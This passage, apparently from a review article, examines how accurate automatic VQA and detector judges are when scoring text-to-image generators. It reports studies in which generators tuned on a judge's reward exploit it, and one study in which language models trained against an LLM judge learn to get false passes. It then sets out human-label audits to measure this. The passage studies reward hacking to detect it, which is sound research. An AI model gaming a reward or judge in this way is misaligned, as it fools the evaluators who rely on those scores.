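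Agarwal and colleagues had also rescored the images with other automatic judges, including a VQA model for colours and objects. The trained critic scored clearly higher on these judges too, and there was little sign in the scores that people would confirm a smaller share of its repairs.

### Tuning on a VQA reward

A search of work published up to early December 2026 found no study that hand-labels images from a generator tuned on a VQA reward and reports the judge's error rates on them, though two studies come close.

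Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations*, tuned language models that write code for short animations. Three vision-language models answered between 4 and 12 questions about each animation, such as whether a particle moved in a spiral. The reward was 1 if the majority verdict was that every answer was true, and 0 otherwise. A held-out judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, graded the results, and people checked its verdicts.

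For the smaller of the two models, the held-out judge agreed with people on 88.2% of outputs before reward tuning and 88.7% after. Wang and colleagues see no clear evidence of reward hacking. But the judge passed only 4.4% of outputs before tuning and 11.1% after, and when nearly everything fails, overall agreement is weak evidence about the few passes. If the labelled outputs passed at these same rates, the agreement figures allow a false-pass rate anywhere from 0 to about 5% before tuning and from 0 to about 11% after, so the rate could have doubled without any visible change in agreement. People also checked only the held-out judge, not the three models that supplied the reward, which are the ones whose errors the training could exploit.

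The second study, *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026), does tune image generators on a VQA-style score, but it doesn't report the judge's error rates against human labels. It used models that can both draw and interpret pictures. The reward was the score that the model's own understanding component gave to "Yes" when it assessed whether an image matched its prompt. That component read the image in the model's internal code, before conversion to pixels.

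Even with the judge's weights frozen, the reward rose in all five training runs on the generator Scale-RAE, while the average score from three preference models fell. The GenEval score dropped by 7.6 points. The images still looked coherent, but their content drifted from the prompt. For example, a white truck became a van. The rank correlation between the frozen judge and the preference models, measured on the generator's current images, fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Part of that fall may have occurred because training raised most images to similar rewards, which shrinks correlations, so the drop in GenEval is better evidence that the judge was rewarding wrong images.

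The same paper reports a very different outcome with a separate VQA judge. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored every finished image and supplied the reward, GenEval scores rose from 0.495 to 0.560 for Scale-RAE and from 0.730 to 0.768 for a second generator, Show-o2. Tuning on a VQA judge can therefore improve a generator by an outside measure. It is unknown what share of the remaining wrong images Qwen2.5-VL-7B would pass, and that share could have risen even as the generators improved.

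## Judge accuracy across successive generations of image generators

A judge can lose accuracy even if nobody tunes a generator against it, because each generation of image generators produces different kinds of images from the last. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. Their human labels cover eight generators, from Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2022) to Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (2025), and are the largest set available for testing whether judges do worse on newer images, though they are much less suited to explaining why.

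### A detector judge that became too strict

Kamath and colleagues first re-examined the original GenEval. Each generator produced one image for each of the 553 prompts, and the six generators built to work with longer, rewritten prompts produced a second set from those. Three people labelled every image, for a total of 23,226 labels. They judged separately whether the image matched the prompt and whether its objects were well formed, so that a badly formed object would not count as a wrong one. The majority answer counted, and all three people agreed on 85% of the images.

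The table shows the results for the original prompts. The last column gives what GenEval would have reported if its detector judge had always passed 85% of correct images and 15% of wrong ones.

| Generator | Correct according to people | Passed by GenEval's judge | Expected with fixed error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5% | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| SDXL | 56.6% | 53.5% | 54.6% |
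| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 75.2% | 69.8% | 67.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 77.0% | 69.6% | 68.9% |
| Flux.1-dev | 73.1% | 62.9% | 66.2% |
| Bagel | 87.7% | 78.8% | 76.4% |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4% | 81.4% | 79.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1% | 75.4% | 80.2% |

GenEval scored the oldest generator about two points too high and the newest 17.7 points too low. Kamath and colleagues attribute the widening gap to drift, but much of it would have appeared without drift. As the share of correct images grows, the score from a judge with fixed error rates falls further below the human score, because the judge has more correct images to wrongly reject and fewer wrong ones to pass. The 85% and 15% figures come from a fit to these eight generators, so the close match is partly built in. They are still plausible, because GenEval's judge matched people on 83% of images when the benchmark came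 out.

Gemini is the clearest exception, with a score so low that the judge must have failed at least 19% of its correct images. Kamath and colleagues attribute this to the detector's training data, a collection of older photographs called COCO. In one case the detector mistook a correctly placed toothbrush for a bird, probably because COCO mostly shows toothbrushes in bathrooms or hands and birds in the sky.

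This error is the opposite of the false passes that tuning should produce. The Gemini images also leave little room to look for false passes, because people rejected only 38 of the 553. Passing all 38 would have raised the score by less than seven points. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for steering a generator as it produces an image, reports a later check in which GPT-5.5 re-examined the 227 images that GenEval's judge had failed. GPT-5.5 found that 190 of them met their prompts, which suggests many false fails, though a model made these judgments instead of people. The check could not reveal false passes, because nobody re-examined the images that had passed.

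### VQA judges on older and newer images

The successor benchmark, GenEval 2, has 800 prompts of 3 to 10 atoms each, with 100 prompts for each atom count. For half of the prompts, people marked which atoms each image showed correctly, and an image counted as correct only if all of its prompt's atoms were. One person labelled each image, after a pilot on 200 images in which three people agreed 91% of the time. Only 35.8% of the best generator's images were correct, so the labelled set includes many incorrect ones.

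Kamath and colleagues used them to test VQAScore, which uses one question about the whole prompt, and TIFA and Soft-TIFA, which use questions about its parts. They ran each metric on several VQA models. The table gives AUROC in percent, pooled across all generators and both kinds of prompt.

| VQA model | Released | VQAScore | TIFA | Soft-TIFA GM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | August 2024 | 87.0 | 89.8 | 93.0 |
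| Qwen2.5-VL | January 2025 | 88.1 | 90.0 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | September 2025 | 92.4 | 91.6 | 94.5 |
| GPT-4o | – | 91.2 | 86.6 | 90.6 |

With the Qwen models, the choice of questions mattered about as much as the choice of model. Soft-TIFA with the oldest Qwen model beat VQAScore with the newest, but with GPT-4o, VQAScore did slightly better. Soft-TIFA is also weak at judging actions, such as one animal chasing another. On images from Flux.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini, people accepted 65% of the action atoms, while Soft-TIFA gave them an average score of 31%.

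The closest result to a test of tuning comes from Kamath and colleagues, who calculated AUROC separately for each generator. With VQAScore, a VQA model separated correct from wrong images well for generators older than the model, but progressively worse for generators released after it. Soft-TIFA's AUROC declined less. They suggest that a question about one atom is less sensitive to changes in the image's overall look, but warn that a larger shift could still affect it.

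The pattern rests on few generators. Only Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini clearly came out after Qwen2.5-VL, and all eight appear to be older than Qwen3-VL, so it isn't yet possible to see the same decline in Qwen3-VL. Only 10 of the 400 labelled images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 were correct. If a judge's true AUROC on those images were 90%, the margin of error would be about 13 points either way by a standard approximation, compared with 4 points for Gemini, which had 124 correct images. The pooled figures are more precise, but they include easy comparisons between correct Gemini images and clearly wrong ones from a 2022 generator. A judge's AUROC on one modern generator is therefore probably lower than 94.5%.

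### Subtler mistakes

The judge's task also got harder because wrong images from newer generators contain fewer errors, which makes them harder to score below correct ones. The average GenEval 2 prompt has 6.5 atoms. Based on the share of atoms that people accepted, a wrong image from Stable Diffusion 2.1 misses more than four of them on average, while a wrong image from Gemini misses only about one and a half.

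Prompt length adds to the effect. All ten of Stable Diffusion 2.1's correct images came from prompts with three or four atoms, so much of the AUROC on its images depends on scoring correct images of simple scenes above failed images of complicated ones. A judge that just gave lower scores to images from longer prompts would do well. That method would work less well for Gemini, whose correct images came from prompts of every length.

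Both effects would lower AUROC on newer generators even if the judge had no trouble with their style. They could also explain why the decline starts later for newer judges, because the newer Qwen models are also better, and a better judge should be able to detect subtler mistakes. Since each of the three Qwen models is both newer and stronger than the last, comparing them can't separate the effect of a judge's age from that of its ability. The atom labels could be used to hold the number of mistakes constant. If VQAScore on Qwen2-VL still did worse on Gemini's images than on SDXL's among five-atom prompts with exactly one atom wrong, the number of mistakes would not be the reason.

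Partial credit makes Soft-TIFA's averages misleading in a similar way. The average Soft-TIFA GM score was above the human score for all eight generators, by 2.7 points for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 13.6 for Gemini. This gap can widen without any change in the judge's leniency or ability to detect errors. Suppose an image gets five of six atoms right, and the judge gives those five a probability of 0.99 and the wrong one 0.10. The judge has detected the error, but the geometric mean is still 0.68. As more of the wrong images contain only one error, the average score rises further above the share of correct images.

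Rewriting prompts can change a generator's images without changing its weights. VQAScore on Qwen2-VL had an AUROC of 89.1 on images from the original prompts and 83.7 on images from the longer, rewritten ones, although the judge was given the original wording both times. Soft-TIFA on the same model fell only slightly, from 93.1 to 92.5. Some of VQAScore's drop may have occurred because the images from rewritten prompts included none from Stable Diffusion 2.1 or SDXL.

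### Which of the eight had reward tuning

If tuning caused the decline, the newer generators were probably tuned on judges like the ones that were less accurate on their images. Public documents give little evidence that they were.

Qwen-Image is the best-documented case. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), its developers first used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse images, here chosen by people. They then ran a smaller round of Flow-GRPO with a reward model they do not identify. They report GenEval scores of 0.87 before these two steps and 0.91 after. Kamath and colleagues measured 81.4% with the original prompts and 87.2% with rewritten ones, so they may have tested the version without reward tuning. Differences in prompts or random noise could also explain the lower score.

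*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) tests DPO on two sizes of Stable Diffusion 3 and reports that people preferred the results. Stability AI lists 3 million "preference data images" among the fine-tuning data for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, but doesn't say whose preferences they record. Training on human choices can change a generator's style, but it doesn't reward images for fooling an automatic judge.

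Stable Diffusion 2.1 came out before the 2023 turtle experiments described earlier. We found no account of SDXL, Flux.1-dev, Bagel or Gemini being tuned on a VQA judge, though for a closed system like Gemini, the lack of a public account is only weak evidence that it wasn't. The study doesn't include any of the eight generators both with and without this tuning, so the labels can't isolate the tuning's effect.

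A VQA judge could also share a generator's errors if a related model captioned the generator's training images. Qwen-Image's developers used Qwen2.5-VL to write captions for its training images and to encode its prompts. If Qwen2.5-VL often captioned images of four pigs as showing three, the generator would learn to draw four when asked for three, and a judge from the same family might mark the image correct. Nobody has measured whether this happened.

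### Large differences without tuning on the judge

*Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* gives an idea of how much a VQA judge's errors can vary for reasons other than tuning against the judge. Li and colleagues asked vision-language models to count objects such as chairs and parts such as the leaflets of a clover. In one comparison, Qwen3.5-4B judged 1,140 images from each of three generators on the same prompts. It saw only the image and a description of what to count, and an image passed if the judge's count matched the number requested. The error rates below follow from the published scores and agreement figures.

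| Generator | Correct according to people | True-pass rate | False-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 92.0% | 93.8% | 33% (30 of 91) |
| Z-Image | 71.3% | 94.7% | 18% (59 of 327) |
| FLUX.2-dev | 66.6% | 94.7% | 42% (160 of 381) |

The true-pass rates are almost equal, but the judge passed wrong images from FLUX.2-dev more than twice as often as those from Z-Image. Qwen3.5 came out in February 2026, after all three generators, so it almost certainly wasn't used as the reward for any of them. Someone who compared a tuned generator with an unrelated untuned one could easily mistake a difference of this size for damage from tuning.

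Much of FLUX.2-dev's high rate comes from traffic lights. It often put several signal heads on one pole, and the labelling rules reject such images because it is unclear what to count. People considered only 16% of its traffic-light images countable, compared with 88% of Qwen-Image-2512's. A judge that can only return a number cannot reject an image as uncountable, so it passes the image if the number matches the prompt. When Li and colleagues gave the judge labelled examples and let it reject images, the three false-pass rates fell to 26%, 11% and 24%. Some of these errors are a matter of definition. The researchers labelled the images themselves, and they disagreed more about traffic lights than about other objects.

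Errors like these can change which generator appears better. People scored Z-Image 4.7 points above FLUX.2-dev, but the judge scored it 3 to 6 points below with each of four sets of instructions. This disagreement disappears without the traffic lights, because people then also rank FLUX.2-dev higher. On 600 images of clover and traffic lights, a stronger judge, GPT-5.5, still had a pass rate 10.6 points too high for traffic lights and 26.7 points too low for clovers. These errors partly cancelled, so its overall score was only 4.3 points too low.

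VQA judges did better on positions. On 390 ordinary images from Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.2-dev, three Qwen3.5 models each agreed with a human labeller on at least 94.8% of verdicts, and none can have passed more than about 14% of the wrong images. In Bhatnagar's comparison, a VQA judge missed many wrong layouts among images that a picker had selected. The good results on ordinary images make it more likely that selection caused those misses, although the Qwen3.5 judges are newer and the generators are different.

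### A judge that overlooks visual flaws

The studies above use pass-or-fail judgments. *ImagenWorld* (Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues, 2026) instead uses ratings from 1 to 5, rescaled to 0 to 1. Three people and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the output of 14 image generators and editors on prompt match, aesthetics, coherence and freedom from visual flaws.

On prompt match, the judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.70 with people's, slightly above the 0.67 between one person and the other two. It rated images 0.07 lower than people did. On visual flaws, the correlation was 0.59, below the 0.64 among people, and the judge's ratings were 0.06 higher than people's, or about a quarter of a point on the original scale. The judge deducted too little for unreadable text, warped edges and similar defects, which fits the earlier finding that a reward based on prompt match was mostly unaffected by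 malformed objects.

A judge's ratings can correlate less with people's on the strongest generator even if the judge is equally accurate on the others. In ImagenWorld, the correlation between the judge's overall ratings and people's on ordinary text-to-image prompts was only 0.39 for GPT-Image-1, which people rated highest, and at least 0.70 for the other nine generators. But people also agreed with each other least about GPT-Image-1, and they gave most of its images similar, high ratings, with a standard deviation of 0.10, against 0.25 for SDXL. If a judge's ratings equalled the human ones plus random error with a standard deviation of 0.15 for both generators, the correlation would be 0.86 for SDXL and 0.55 for GPT-Image-1.

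The average ratings do not show the judge becoming more lenient with newer generators. The judge gave GPT-Image-1 0.92 and people gave it 0.91, while Qwen-Image got 0.86 from the judge and 0.87 from people. These averages combine all four criteria, so the judge could be too lenient about defects and still match people's averages if it is too harsh about how well images follow the prompt.

### A comparison that would isolate tuning

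To separate tuning from everything else that changes between generators, researchers would have to start from one base generator and tune two copies of it, each on a different VQA judge. Both copies should have the same training prompts and the same number of steps. People would then label images from the base generator and both copies, and both judges would grade all of them. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

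| | Base generator | Copy tuned on judge A | Copy tuned on judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A's false-pass rate | 15% | 40% | 25% |
| Judge B's false-pass rate | 15% | 25% | 40% |

Each judge loses 10 points of accuracy on images from the generator copy tuned against the other judge, and 25 points on images from the copy tuned against it. Subtler mistakes and a change of style could explain the 10-point loss, but they can't easily explain the extra 15 points, because each copy causes this extra loss only for the judge it was tuned against. If the judges share some weaknesses, part of the 10-point loss also comes from images that fool both, and the 15 points would understate the damage from tuning. Using judges from different model families would reduce these shared weaknesses.

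## Measuring the drop with human labels

A much smaller audit can show whether a judge makes more mistakes on one tuned generator's images than on those of its base version. People label images from both, without knowing which generator made each one, and the judge grades the same images. The same labels can then be reused to test other judges.

### Collecting and labelling the images

Both generators produce images from the same prompts, so that neither gets easier ones, and from the same seeds, which fix the starting noise. Sharing seeds has a limited benefit because many of the base generator's wrong images have no wrong tuned counterpart. According to Bhatnagar's automatic judges, tuning turned 51.7% of the base generator's failed images into correct ones. The prompts should include some from the tuning run and some new ones, because a trick that the generator learned on its training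 prompts may be rarer on other prompts.

The labelling screen should hide the generator and the judge's verdict, and show the images in random order. The labellers also need written rules. Before Bhatnagar's team wrote rules for disputed cases, two labellers disagreed on 46 of 407 images, mostly over colours. The same person was stricter in 44 of the 46. Under the rules, an object has a colour if that colour covers most of its visible surface, and a traffic light's colour is that of its housing. Reflections don't count as objects, and two merged objects count as two only if each is still recognisable as a whole. Agreement then rose to 396 of 408 images, though the labellers knew these images were in dispute.

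Leaving a labelling rule unwritten can also bias the comparison between base and tuned images. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* found extra objects much more often in base images than in tuned ones, so a labeller who accepts four pigs for "three pigs" will mostly favour the base generator.

Labellers need separate questions for prompt match and image quality. *COMFYCLAW* (2026), which presents a system for improving image-generation workflows, had people give each image a single mark from 1 to 5 for prompt match, beauty and technical quality together. A picture that matches the prompt but has a distorted hand and a beautiful picture with the wrong number of objects might both get a 3, so these marks can't be used to calculate a false-pass rate. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026), an evaluation method for image generators, uses a separate question for each. Its labellers judge prompt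 match with a checklist and are told to ignore style. This instruction is especially useful after tuning, which often changes the style.

In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026) had the same six trained people label images using several annotation formats. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between labelers that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

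| What people judged | Format | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Visual flaws | One mark from 1 to 5 | 0.39 |
| Visual flaws | Painting over the flawed areas | 0.82 |
| Accuracy of lettering | Yes or no | 0.63 |
| Accuracy of lettering | One mark from 1 to 5 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy of lettering | Right or wrong for each word | 0.89 |

Eldesokey and colleagues used yes/no questions for objects, counts and positions, but did not test other formats for them. Word-by-word labels still give a pass or fail for the lettering, which is correct only if every word is right and nothing is added.

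### Labelling mistakes that look like judge errors

Even a few labelling mistakes can make a judge appear to have got worse. Suppose the judge passes 95% of correct images and 15% of wrong ones from both generators, and that labellers mislabel correct and wrong images at the same rate.

| | Base generator | Tuned generator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct images | 500 | 800 |
| Wrong images | 500 | 200 |
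| True false-pass rate | 15% | 15% |
| Measured rate if 2% of labels are mistaken | 16.6% | 21.0% |
| Measured rate if 5% of labels are mistaken | 19.0% | 28.9% |

The tuned generator makes many correct images and few wrong ones, so correct images mislabelled as wrong make up a larger share of all the images labelled as wrong. The judge rightly passes nearly all of these mislabelled images, and each counts as a false pass. With 5% of labels mistaken, the false-pass rate appears to rise by 10 points even though the judge has not changed.

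A second person should therefore check every image that the first labeller marks as wrong, mixed with a random sample of the others, and a third person should settle disagreements. Rechecking only the images on which the labeller and the judge disagree would inflate the judge's measured accuracy, because it would correct only the labelling mistakes that lower it.

The random sample also shows how reliable the labels are. Raw agreement can mislead when most labels are the same, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

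κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In a human check by Yin and colleagues, two people agreed on 88% of 1,806 decisions about parts of prompts, but kappa was only 0.46. These figures imply they would have agreed on about 78% by chance.

### Estimating the change

The main results are the tuned generator's false-pass rate minus the base generator's, and the same difference for the true-pass rate. A bootstrap over prompts gives the uncertainty. A program draws prompts at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the audit used. It keeps all the images for each drawn prompt, from both generators, and recalculates the differences. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the values for each difference form its 95% confidence interval. Drawing single images instead would make the intervals too narrow if each prompt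 has several images, because a judge that misreads one of them is more likely to misread the others.

The rates also need to be calculated separately for each type of prompt. Suppose the judge passes 10% of wrong images for counting prompts and 40% for position prompts, whichever generator made them. If the base generator's 120 wrong images are split evenly between the two types, the judge's false-pass rate on them is 25%. If 100 of the tuned generator's 120 wrong images are for counting prompts, the rate is 15%. The judge's apparent 10-point improvement comes entirely from the different mix of prompts among the wrong images.

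To remove this effect, the researchers can weight the tuned generator's rates by the base generator's mix, which gives 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%. The unadjusted 15% describes the images the tuned generator makes, while the adjusted 25% shows that the judge is no better or worse on either type of prompt. If labellers mark each part of the prompt separately, the same method can adjust for the number of mistakes in each image.

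### Why rejected images need labels too

To save effort, a developer might have people check only the images that the judge passed. In this invented example, that check would make the judge look more reliable than before.

| | Base generator | Tuned generator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct images, passed | 450 of 500 | 720 of 800 |
| Wrong images, passed | 75 of 500 | 60 of 200 |
| False-pass rate | 15% | 30% |
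| Share of passed images that are correct | 86% | 92% |

The false-pass rate doubles, but a larger share of the passed images is correct because the generator makes fewer wrong images. Labels on passed images can measure only that share, shown in the last row. The false-pass rate also depends on how many wrong images the judge rejected, and nobody has counted those.

Medical researchers have the same problem when the patients who get a more reliable test to confirm a disease are mostly those who tested positive on a first test. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) compares ways to correct for it. The simplest is to weight each checked case by the inverse of its chance of being checked.

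Suppose people label half of the tuned generator's 780 passed images and a tenth of its 220 rejected ones. They find 30 wrong images among the passed and 14 among the rejected. The raw false-pass rate is 30 / 44, or 68%. Each passed image stands for 2 images and each rejected image for 10, so the corrected rate is

(30 × 2) / (30 × 2 + 14 × 10) = 60 / 200 = 30%

The same weights correct the true-pass rate from 98% to 90%. That estimate depends on only 8 correct images among the 22 rejected ones that people labelled, so one more or fewer would change it noticeably. A simulation study, *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found that such corrections perform poorly when there are few false negatives, which here are correct images that the judge rejected. Labelling a random sample of all images avoids the need for weights.

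### How many images to label

The precision of the false-pass rate depends on the number of wrong images. To compare two rates p₁ and p₂, each generator needs about

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

wrong images, where p is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 sets a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. As a check on the formula, rates of 90% and 95% give 435 per group, the same as in an example by Monti, Ambrogi and Sardanelli (2024), in *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance*.

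For a rise from 15% to 30%, p is 0.225 and n is about 120. Dividing n by the share of images that are wrong gives the number of images to label.

| False-pass rate rises from 15% to | Wrong images per generator | Images to label if half are wrong | Images to label if a fifth are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 120 | 240 | 600 |
| 25% | 250 | 500 | 1,250 |
| 20% | 905 | 1,810 | 4,525 |

If half of the base images and a fifth of the tuned ones are wrong, an audit that labels one image per prompt from each generator needs about 400 prompts, not 600. Those prompts would yield about 200 wrong base images and 80 wrong tuned ones, and the extra wrong base images make up for the shortage of wrong tuned ones.

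These numbers assume that the judge's errors are independent. If each prompt had four wrong images and the judge's errors on them had a correlation of 0.3, the audit would need 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 times as many wrong images, so adding prompts is better than adding images per prompt. Detecting the same rise within a single prompt type would take about 120 wrong images of that type from each generator.

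A doubling of the false-pass rate is cheap to detect. *COMFYCLAW* paid people $0.10 per image. At that price, 1,200 labels would cost $120. A checklist takes longer than a single mark, and second labels add to the cost, but the total would still be small next to the cost of most tuning runs.

### Following the error through training

Labelling images from several checkpoints (saved versions of the generator during tuning) shows when the judge's errors begin to grow. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tracked a judge's errors during training in this way, but for text. It trained small language models to solve school mathematics problems, with another language model's verdict as the reward and no KL penalty. The problems had known answers, so the experiment needed no human labels.

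Wang fixed each judge's threshold before training at the score that passed 80% of correct solutions. When the smallest model trained against a judge with 3 billion parameters, the false-pass rate rose from 27% to an average of 86% over steps 101 to 150. With a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, it rose from 16% to 47%. Against the smaller judge, the rate had risen halfway from its starting value to 100% after about 26 steps. Labeling only the first and last checkpoints would not have shown how early this happened.

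*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic checkers used in training, warns that tests on a fixed set of outputs may understate how often a model in training finds false passes. It notes that nobody had measured this directly. Wang's experiment partly does so, but only for text.

People can't label images every few training steps, but a team can save several checkpoints and start by labeling images from the first and last. If the judge's error rates differ between the two, the team can label images from the checkpoints in between, choosing more from early in training. Plotting the error rates against the KL divergence from the base generator makes runs with different learning rates easier to compare.

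The images for each checkpoint should be a random sample. *VeriFine* (2026), a training method for models that reason about physical tasks, rebuilds its judge's test set with high- and low-scoring outputs from the newly updated model. It chooses cases where the verdicts are uncertain or inconsistent, which is useful for improving a judge but would distort the false-pass rate.

The audit should also include best-of-N images from the base generator, chosen by the judge under test. These show how much accuracy the judge loses when selection favors mistakes the base generator already makes. For a fair comparison, N should be large enough that the selected images score about as high as the tuned ones. If the judge still passes a much larger share of the wrong images from the tuned generator than of the wrong selected images, tuning has probably produced new kinds of misleading image.

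### Correcting benchmark scores

Once an audit has measured a judge's error rates, developers can use them to correct its scores. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a long-established formula, which in the terms used here is

share of correct images = (share passed − false-pass rate) / (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

In the earlier example, the judge passes 78% of the tuned generator's images. With the rates measured on those images (90% and 30%), the formula gives the correct figure, 80%. With the base generator's rates (90% and 15%), it gives 84%, which is further from the correct figure than the uncorrected 78%.

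Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works when the share of correct outputs changes, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same. Tuning may change those rates, so a developer needs human labels from the tuned generator before relying on the correction.

### Resetting the threshold

A developer can also choose a new threshold for the judge. The study by Yin and colleagues described earlier explains why a threshold that works on random images can fail on selected ones. In their main test, the system shows the user the first of up to 16 images that a picker rates below a risk threshold, or nothing if none qualifies. Risk is 1 minus the Soft-TIFA GM score.

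Such a threshold can fail even if the picker's accuracy on each prompt never changes. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard. An image for an easy prompt passes 80% of the time, and 5% of those passes are wrong. An image for a hard prompt passes 10% of the time, and 60% of those passes are wrong. Among random images that pass, 11% are wrong, because most come from easy prompts. With 16 attempts per prompt, the system shows an image for nearly every easy prompt and for 81% of the hard ones, so 30% of the images it shows are wrong.

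Yin and colleagues found that this change in the mix of prompts raised the average loss by 0.108. The loss is also 1 minus Soft-TIFA GM, but a separate target judge calculates it. Showing the first passing image instead of a typical passing image lowered the loss by only 0.009, which is within the margin of error. When the system showed the lowest-risk image of 16, the choice of image lowered the loss by 0.094, nearly cancelling the effect of the prompt mix. The target judge's scores therefore gave no sign that stronger selection favoured misleading images. However, the picker (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) and the target judge (Qwen3-VL-8B) are both Qwen models, so they may miss the same mistakes.

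Their procedure, SHIP, calibrates the threshold on the images that the system would really show. The developer lists candidate thresholds in advance and runs the whole system on separate calibration prompts. For each threshold, the target judge scores the images shown, and a program calculates

average loss + √(log(1/δ′) / (2n))

where n is the number of images shown and δ′ is the permitted chance of error for that threshold. The program chooses the most permissive threshold for which this total is within the target. To be 90% confident after trying 201 thresholds, it sets δ′ to 0.1/201. With 175 images shown, the safety margin is then about 0.15.

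With at least 90% probability, the threshold keeps the average loss on future images within the target. This guarantee holds only if the calibration prompts are a random sample of those the system will receive and the system stays the same. Further tuning changes the generator, so the developer has to repeat the calibration for every new version.

The table shows results on 400 test prompts with a target loss of 0.30.

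| Images used to set the threshold | Prompts that got an image | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 images for each calibration prompt | 57.3% | 0.310 |
| One image for each calibration prompt | 47.3% | 0.196 |
| The images the system would show (SHIP) | 43.8% | 0.162 |

These losses are averages of partial scores, so 0.310 doesn't mean 31% of the images were wrong. Its 95% interval ran from 0.267 to 0.355, so the first method may have met the target. That method also treated 6,400 images from 400 prompts as independent, which made its safety margin too small. Using one image per prompt produced about three-quarters of the improvement, so calibrating on the images shown can explain only the rest.

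The formal guarantee doesn't cover the results in the table, because they used a smaller margin that didn't account for trying many thresholds. In a separate test with the full margin, the average loss stayed below 0.30 in all 200 random splits of the prompts, though every split reused the same generated images.

In all these tests, another model defines the loss, so the guarantee applies to that model's verdicts, not people's. Yin and colleagues also had people check the images shown, without telling them which method had set the threshold. They marked at least one part as wrong or uncertain in 38% of images when the threshold came from all 16 images, and in 28% with SHIP. People could replace the target judge during calibration, and the guarantee would then apply to their verdicts. With only a few candidate thresholds, they would have to label at most a few images per prompt.

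A low average loss can also hide poor results on hard prompts. For prompts with nine or ten atoms, the system showed only five images, with an average loss of 0.398. For some pickers, no threshold meets the target. This happened when VQAScore chose the best of four images, even though its scores separated good images from bad ones fairly well (AUROC 0.91).

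## Warning signs that need no new human labels

Automatic signals are useful mainly for deciding which checkpoints people should label, since a program can score images from every checkpoint and people can label images from only a few. Most of these signals are nonzero even for an untuned generator, so each must be compared with its value on images that the untuned generator makes from the same prompts and seeds.

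### The gap between two judges

The simplest signal compares the judge used for tuning with a held-out judge, one that played no part in tuning the generator or selecting its images. Both grade the same base and tuned images, and a program calculates

gap = (rise in the tuning judge's pass rate) − (rise in the held-out judge's pass rate)

Comparing the rises in two judges' pass rates cancels out a constant difference in strictness, but not a difference in accuracy. For example, the tuning judge might pass 95% of correct images and 5% of wrong ones, while the held-out judge passes 80% and 20%. If the share of correct images goes from 50% to 80%, the tuning judge's pass rate rises by 27 points and the held-out judge's by 18. The 9-point gap is a false alarm, since neither judge got worse. A team with old labels for base images can remove the gap by dividing each judge's rise by the difference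 between the shares of correct and wrong images it passes. In this example, 27 / 0.90 and 18 / 0.60 both equal 30 points, which is the actual rise in the share of correct images.

If a clear gap remains after this correction, only human labels can show which judge's error rates have changed. Researchers have often plotted such gaps for tuned generators but have seldom checked them against human labels. Bhatnagar did, and found that neither judge was right. The study's detector judge and VQA judge also disagreed about another generator, FLUX.1-dev. Best-of-16 selection trailed tuning by 8.1 points when both judges had to pass an image, but led by 0.3 points when only the VQA judge did. Nobody labelled those images. Bhatnagar recommends using a judge of a different kind from both the reward and the picker, or checking the selected images by hand.

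*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the generator FLUX.2-dev was tuned only on a VQA reward. For each prompt, Qwen3.6-27B answered about 18 yes/no questions, and the reward was the share answered "yes". Two held-out judges, Gemini-3.5-flash and GPT-5.4, then compared tuned images with images from the base model. Each preferred the tuned image only about 37% of the time, even at the best of five checkpoints, which was a clear warning sign. These judges considered beauty and technical quality as well as prompt match, so the tuned images may have followed their prompts better but looked worse. However, the tuned images in the published examples had also lost style and scenery that the prompt requested, which this kind of checklist is meant to catch.

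### Asking the question another way

A generator tuned on one form of question may learn to exploit that form. A program can check for this by asking the same model one question about the whole prompt and separate questions about its parts, then counting the images on which the verdicts differ. If the reward used the whole-prompt question, the suspicious images are those that pass it but fail a part. If the reward used separate questions, the suspicious images are those that pass every part but fail the whole, such as a picture in which the wrong person is angry.

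Bhatnagar's study gives some idea of what this comparison might catch. The picker used a whole-prompt question and the VQA judge used separate ones, and 85% of the selected images that the judge rejected in the first check were wrong. However, the picker and the judge were also different models, so the result can't be attributed to the separate questions alone. With a single model, the comparison would probably catch fewer mistakes. Its use on tuned generators is still only a proposal. False alarms are likely for actions, because separate questions reject many correct images of them, so disagreement would grow as the generator learned to draw actions properly.

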